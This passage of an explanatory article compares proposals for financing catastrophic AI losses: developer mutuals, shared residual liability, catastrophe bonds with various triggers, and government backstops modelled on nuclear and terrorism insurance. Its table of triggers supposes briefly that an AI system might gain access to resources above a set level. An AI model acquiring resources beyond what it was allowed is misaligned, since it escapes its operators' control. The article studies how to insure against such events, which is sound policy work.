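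Operators owe nothing above the limit. Congress would decide whether to pay the rest, and the act names no source for the money. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, did more than $90bn of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8bn. Critics therefore call the act a subsidy, while supporters argue that victims get faster, more secure payment than they would from ordinary lawsuits.

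The second layer has never had to pay. The largest set of claims, from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, came to about $71m, and private insurers covered all of it.

The charge may have made reactors safer anyway, because each operator could owe $158m per reactor for a mistake at another operator's plant. Reddy, a commentator, argues that this liability is partly why operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

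INPO has other sources of power, though. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to its members' own plants, requires those members to belong to INPO. It is also the only company that sells the $1.06bn of property cover that regulators require at each site. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose insurance it needs to operate.

### What later calls would do to the $1 billion example

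Suppose the five developers replace their $1 billion pool with promises to share losses. If one of them suffers a $1 billion loss, all five pay $200m each. The mutual holds no capital, so membership costs an average of $10m a year for losses and $4m for expenses. The total of $14m is less than half the pool's $30m.

A rich developer that keeps its own risk expects to lose $10m a year, so joining would cost it only $4m more. It would swap a 1% chance of paying $1 billion for about a 5% chance of paying $200m.

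The mutual also doesn't need to know the odds of a loss if it collects from members afterwards. If the true chance is 5% instead of 1%, it makes more calls, and each member would expect to pay $500m over ten years instead of $100m. The members need to agree only on how risky they are compared with one another, which is difficult but easier than agreeing on the probability of an event that has never happened.

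The low price depends on members still having money after a disaster. If one event struck all five members, each would owe the others as much as they owed it, and would be left with its own $1 billion loss. Like a reinsurer, the mutual benefits from pooling separate accidents, but it has no premiums from unrelated risks such as hurricanes to help pay for an accident that hits every member.

### The proposal for a mutual of frontier developers

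*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual. It argues that courts are slow and poorly equipped to handle AI accidents, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement instead of an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual with its members' money at risk would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool research on preventing them.

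The case for pooling research is strong. Suppose a programme costing $10m a year would halve each of five developers' 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss. A developer that paid for it alone would reduce its own expected losses by only $5m a year, so none would. Together, the five would reduce their expected losses by $25m a year, and a mutual could fund the programme by charging each of them $2m a year.

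Trout and colleagues add that the mutual should buy reinsurance and use reinsurers' expertise, but they don't expect reinsurers to supply most of the money. They think mutuals have the best record of combining sound finances with effective private rules. One of their precedents is the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment, according to an earlier article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist.

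But there are far fewer frontier developers than there were houses in Philadelphia. Five developers would have to promise $3bn each to match the $15bn that 95 reactors provide. Three billion dollars is about 2% of Anthropic's cash and investments in September, but ten times the assets of the developer with $300m. If two of the five could not pay, the other three would owe $5bn each.

The richest members would in effect guarantee the poorest. Even in the $1 billion example, the developer with $300m could pay one call of $200m but not a second. Richer members would probably demand collateral from it, or the right to inspect it closely. All the members would also have to agree on how to allocate votes. If votes were proportional to contributions, the largest member could control the mutual, and if each member had one vote, small developers could commit the large ones' money.

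Rivalry is another obstacle. American utilities mostly served different regions, so a utility wouldn't lose customers by showing another how it ran a reactor. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a developer that described a near miss to a rival's engineers might reveal what its next model could do. The mutual could employ its own investigators and pass on only the lessons, though with five members it would be hard to hide whose accident it was.

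Members might also be lenient with one another, because strict standards would slow them all down. Trout and colleagues expect the reverse, since a notorious accident at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation. Their argument is convincing for accidents that become public, but less so for near misses that members could keep quiet.

### Competition law

Competitors that jointly set standards and charges could break competition law. Members might use a safety rule to delay a smaller rival's new model, or agree to release models more slowly and keep prices high. American courts often judge cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive this test, but suggests that Congress could remove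 the doubt with an explicit exemption.

American insurers already have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law where states regulate them, but it doesn't cover boycotts. If the law required AI developers to buy insurance and the mutual was the only seller, the mutual could put a developer out of business by refusing to admit it.

The shipowners' clubs offer some reassurance on competition law. The European Commission began investigating in 2010 whether their agreements restricted competition, and closed the case in 2012 without finding a breach. The clubs can argue that none of them could offer such large cover alone, and AI developers could make a similar argument, provided they admitted newcomers on fair terms.

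### Making the other developers pay

Friedman's main proposal is "shared residual liability". If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The scheme doesn't require a mutual. He models it on the state guaranty funds for failed insurers.

Suppose the developer with $300m causes the $1 billion loss. It pays all $300m, and the other four pay $175m each if they are equally risky. Victims receive the full amount. The responsible developer gets no protection, since it loses everything before the others pay.

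The other four now have a reason to care how the small developer behaves. The $2m testing programme that saved it only $1.5m a year would also save the others a combined $3.5m, or almost $0.9m each. Any one of them could cover the $0.5m shortfall and still save money.

Friedman would set each developer's share by its riskiness, using a formula that might include computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. Those inputs measure a developer's size better than how careful it is, so a developer that doubled its testing might not owe any less. The formula would also need some measure of safety.

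Requiring the responsible developer to exhaust its own money first preserves its reason to be careful. But Friedman notes that bankruptcy could destroy a company that was close to a safety breakthrough, or send its staff and models to a less careful one. He suggests alternatives, such as a fixed threshold above which the developer receives loans it must repay. A fixed threshold would be risky with very rich developers. If it were $10bn and Anthropic caused $50bn of harm, competitors would have to lend it $40bn even though Anthropic could have paid the whole bill.

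Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also works only if courts hold the first developer liable. And like the mutual, it relies on the other developers still having money after the disaster.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money in advance, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay later. The company that wants protection, called the sponsor, sets up a special-purpose company with no other business. Investors buy that company's bonds, and it puts their money into safe assets in a trust. Each year the sponsor pays a premium, which goes to the investors along with the interest on the assets.

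The contract defines a trigger, such as a hurricane of a certain strength. If the trigger occurs before the bond matures, which typically takes about three years, the special-purpose company pays some or all of the investors' money to the sponsor. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

If the sponsor and investors underestimated the odds of a payout, the investors bear the loss, up to the amount they invested. The sponsor normally knows what it will pay for the whole term, unlike a developer that has to renew its insurance every year. After a payout, though, the sponsor has to find new investors, who will probably want a higher return.

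A catastrophe bond, like any separate trust, loses the savings from pooling. It relies instead on investors who want a risk unrelated to the rest of their portfolio.

### Reti and Weil's AI bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an article by Reti and Weil, proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. It estimates the yearly payment, as a percentage of the money in the trust, with a simple formula:

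**yearly payment = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss**

Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. For AI, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, because the odds are so uncertain. The payment is then 10% to 14% of the size of the bonds, so if five developers paid $10m each, they could support bonds of about $350m to $500m. Reti and Weil regard this as a starting point and think the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years.

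With the 1% chance of loss in the worked example, their multiples give a yearly payment of 5% to 7% of the cover. For $1 billion of cover, that is $50m to $70m, or $54m to $74m with expenses. A developer that funded the $1 billion itself would pay about $60m a year after counting the interest on the money, so a bond would save it little or nothing. A bond would be more useful to a developer that could not raise $1 billion but could afford the payments.

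The proposal would also encourage safety by having independent assessors score each developer on a "Catastrophic Risk Index" and adding a surcharge for worse scores. On a $500m bond, a surcharge of one percentage point would cost $5m a year, so a developer could justify a $2m testing programme to avoid it. The index does not exist yet. Trout and colleagues object that investors know far less about a model than its developer does, so somebody would still have to do the inspections and estimates that an insurer does.

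AI bonds would also be less attractive to investors than hurricane bonds, because an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares too. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could bet against those shares at the same time. But the bet would lose money whenever the shares rose, and investors would want a higher payment to make up for it.

They argue that even a failed sale would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. That inference is weak, because investors might also refuse to buy if they already owned too many technology shares or did not trust the trigger.

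### Choosing a trigger

Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | When the bond pays | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders the developer to pay damages | It may take years |
| Measured event | An AI system does something specific, such as gaining access to resources above a set level | The event may cause little harm, or harm may occur without it |
| Industry losses | AI losses across the industry pass a set total | People must agree on which losses AI caused |

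Two events in 2026 show how hard it would be to choose a trigger. A trigger based on an AI system breaking into another company's servers would have led to a payout after the Hugging Face break-in, though nobody has shown that it caused a loss anywhere near $1bn. With a trigger of $5bn in industry losses, a payout would have depended on whether the $6.3bn Binance theft counted as an AI loss.

Court awards most closely match what the developer owes, but they can take years. The legal fight over Merck's NotPetya losses ended more than six years after the attack. A three-year bond would have matured long before then, unless its terms kept the investors' money in the trust.

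Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers. A measured event would move investors' money into a locked account, and a court ruling would release it. This would stop the money from returning to investors too early, but victims would still have to wait for the court. The money would also not be released for a disaster that nobody had listed in advance.

Insurers have already sold bonds against cyber disasters. The London insurer Beazley arranged the first in January 2023, for $45m, and its three PoleStar Re bonds of 2024 raised $510m in total. Those bonds pay out when Beazley's own losses from a cyber disaster exceed a set amount. Hannover Re, a German reinsurer, sold a $13.75m bond that pays out if a cloud service is down for long enough.

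Cyber catastrophe bonds are a limited precedent for an AI developer's bond. Beazley has thousands of customers and checks each claim before it counts towards the trigger. It also pays the losses below the trigger itself, so it has a reason to choose its customers carefully. Investors in a developer's bond would have no insurer to check claims and screen risks for them. Even for cyber risks, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

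### Why a government can carry rare, large losses

A government can promise to pay for a disaster without setting money aside, because it can borrow after the disaster and tax people for decades to repay the debt. If an AI accident left $100bn of damages unpaid, the American government could borrow that sum at 4% and repay it over 30 years for about $5.8bn a year, or roughly $44 per household. It can also wait a century for fees to cover its losses, which no insurer's shareholders would do.

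A government could therefore charge $14m a year for the $1 billion cover, enough for expected losses and expenses. Taxpayers would bear the risk for nothing, whereas the pool's investors want $16m a year for bearing it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that the cost of bearing a risk becomes negligible when enough taxpayers share it, but only if the risk is unrelated to the rest of their income. An AI disaster that caused a recession would not meet that condition, because people would owe more tax just as they were earning less.

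Governments carry some of this risk even if they never promise to. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that no government can credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster or to rescue a critical industry. A formal scheme at least lets the government charge for that protection in advance.

Charging the right price is harder. Officials usually know less about the risk than the companies they cover, and people who benefit from a low price will fight an increase. The federal flood insurance programme got so far into debt that in 2017 Congress cancelled $16bn of what it owed. The government used to cover nuclear operators' losses above their private insurance, and it set each plant's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. Better maintenance did not lower the fee, so, as Trout points out, the fee could influence only how large a plant the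 operator built.

A developer that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to be careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state compensation can leave companies with the profits and the public with the losses, and may lead to a "race to the bottom" in AI regulation. It reports that few scholars support fully state-funded compensation, except where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

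### The terrorism programme

The American terrorism programme shows how a government can bring insurers back to a market. Congress created it in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and the government shares the largest losses. Its 2019 extension runs to the end of 2027.

The programme pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200m. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of policy. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until total losses reach $100bn a year.

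For example, an insurer with $2bn of those premiums has a deductible of $400m. If an attack costs it $1bn, it pays the $400m plus 20% of the other $600m, or $520m in total, and the government pays the remaining $480m. The insurer pays nothing in advance for this protection, although the Treasury can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on commercial policyholders.

Trout and colleagues credit the programme with giving insurers the confidence to return, but they also call it "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has led to less care. The Treasury has never certified an attack, so how well the programme pays claims is untested.

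Britain charges for similar protection. According to CSIS, the government backed a reinsurer, Pool Re, in 1993 after an IRA bombing campaign had driven reinsurers out of the market. Pool Re is a mutual that insurers pay premiums into before any attack. The Treasury lends it money if its funds run out, so insurers contribute before taxpayers do. Since 2018 it has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism.

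### Proposals for an AI backstop

Trout's two 2024 papers divide AI catastrophes into those that private insurers could cover and those they could not. For the insurable ones, only developers in the supply chain would be liable, even if they had not been careless, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout would cap their liability well above what a developer could be expected to pay, but he doubts that raising the cap much beyond $200bn would make developers more careful. A $200bn cap would be ten times the $20bn that he later thought insurers could cover.

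For uninsurable catastrophes, the government would cover developers directly. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. If a run had an estimated 0.1% chance of causing a $100bn disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100m. If the true chance was 0.5%, taxpayers would be subsidizing the run by $400m.

Trout would estimate the odds by surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a higher score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

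**score = log (actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)**

If 30% of experts put the risk above 1% but the group predicted that only 20% would, that answer scores about +0.4. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so an honest answer should score best on average, as long as most other people answer honestly too.

A developer would still want to understate its own risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, but the developer could then gain by exaggerating risks that would raise its rivals' fees. The method also cannot produce knowledge that nobody has, so if every expert is guessing, it can only reward honest guesses. Trout says the method needs more testing.

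The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more to projects that several developers support. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers give $1m each, the project receives $25m, of which the government provides $20m. If one developer gives $5m alone, the government adds nothing.

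*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance would cover the most extreme events. The pool would differ greatly from the nuclear operators' second layer, which pays only for rare disasters. Large developers can already afford their recurring losses, so pooling them would add little to the money available after a catastrophe.

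CSIS stays closer to the nuclear model. It suggests about $500m of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with a government backstop above both. In the worked example, insurers would pay $500m of the $1bn loss and the five developers would pay $100m each, so taxpayers would pay nothing. For a $20bn pool, each developer would have to promise $4bn.

The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. CSIS wants it to specify the type of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. Otherwise, lawsuits over the definition could continue through the scheme's first decade. An official could certify an event faster than a court could assign blame, but might face political pressure to certify one that didn't qualify.

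CSIS would prepare the backstop now but wait for better incident data before setting its terms. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls for insurers' yearly disaster estimates to start now, which would help decide how large losses should be before the government starts paying. CSIS also argues that a backstop that never pays out costs taxpayers nothing. It would cost them no cash, but a free guarantee can make the companies it protects less careful from the day Congress enacts it. Trout and colleagues would have the government ask for something in return, such as fees or stronger security. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models.

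The table compares who would hold losses of different sizes. The last column covers events such as a pandemic that costs trillions of dollars, where even a government could probably compensate only some of the victims.

| Proposal | Routine losses | A $1 billion loss | Tens of billions | Societal catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mutual (Trout and colleagues) | Developers and ordinary insurers | Insurers and the mutual | The mutual, with some bonds | Government |
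| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | The responsible developer | The responsible developer, then the others | The responsible developer, then the others | All developers until their money runs out, then victims |
| AI bonds (Reti and Weil) | Ordinary insurers | Investors for up to $500m at first, then the developer | Investors for up to $5bn if the market grows, then the developer | No holder beyond the bonds |
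| Compulsory insurance and state cover (Trout) | Ordinary liability rules | Private insurers | Private insurers as far as they can, then government | Government |
| Three tiers (Stetler) | Private insurers and an industry pool | Private insurers, with federal reinsurance | Federal reinsurance | Federal reinsurance |
| Staged backstop (CSIS) | Private insurers | Private insurers for $500m, then an industry pool | The industry pool, then government | Government |
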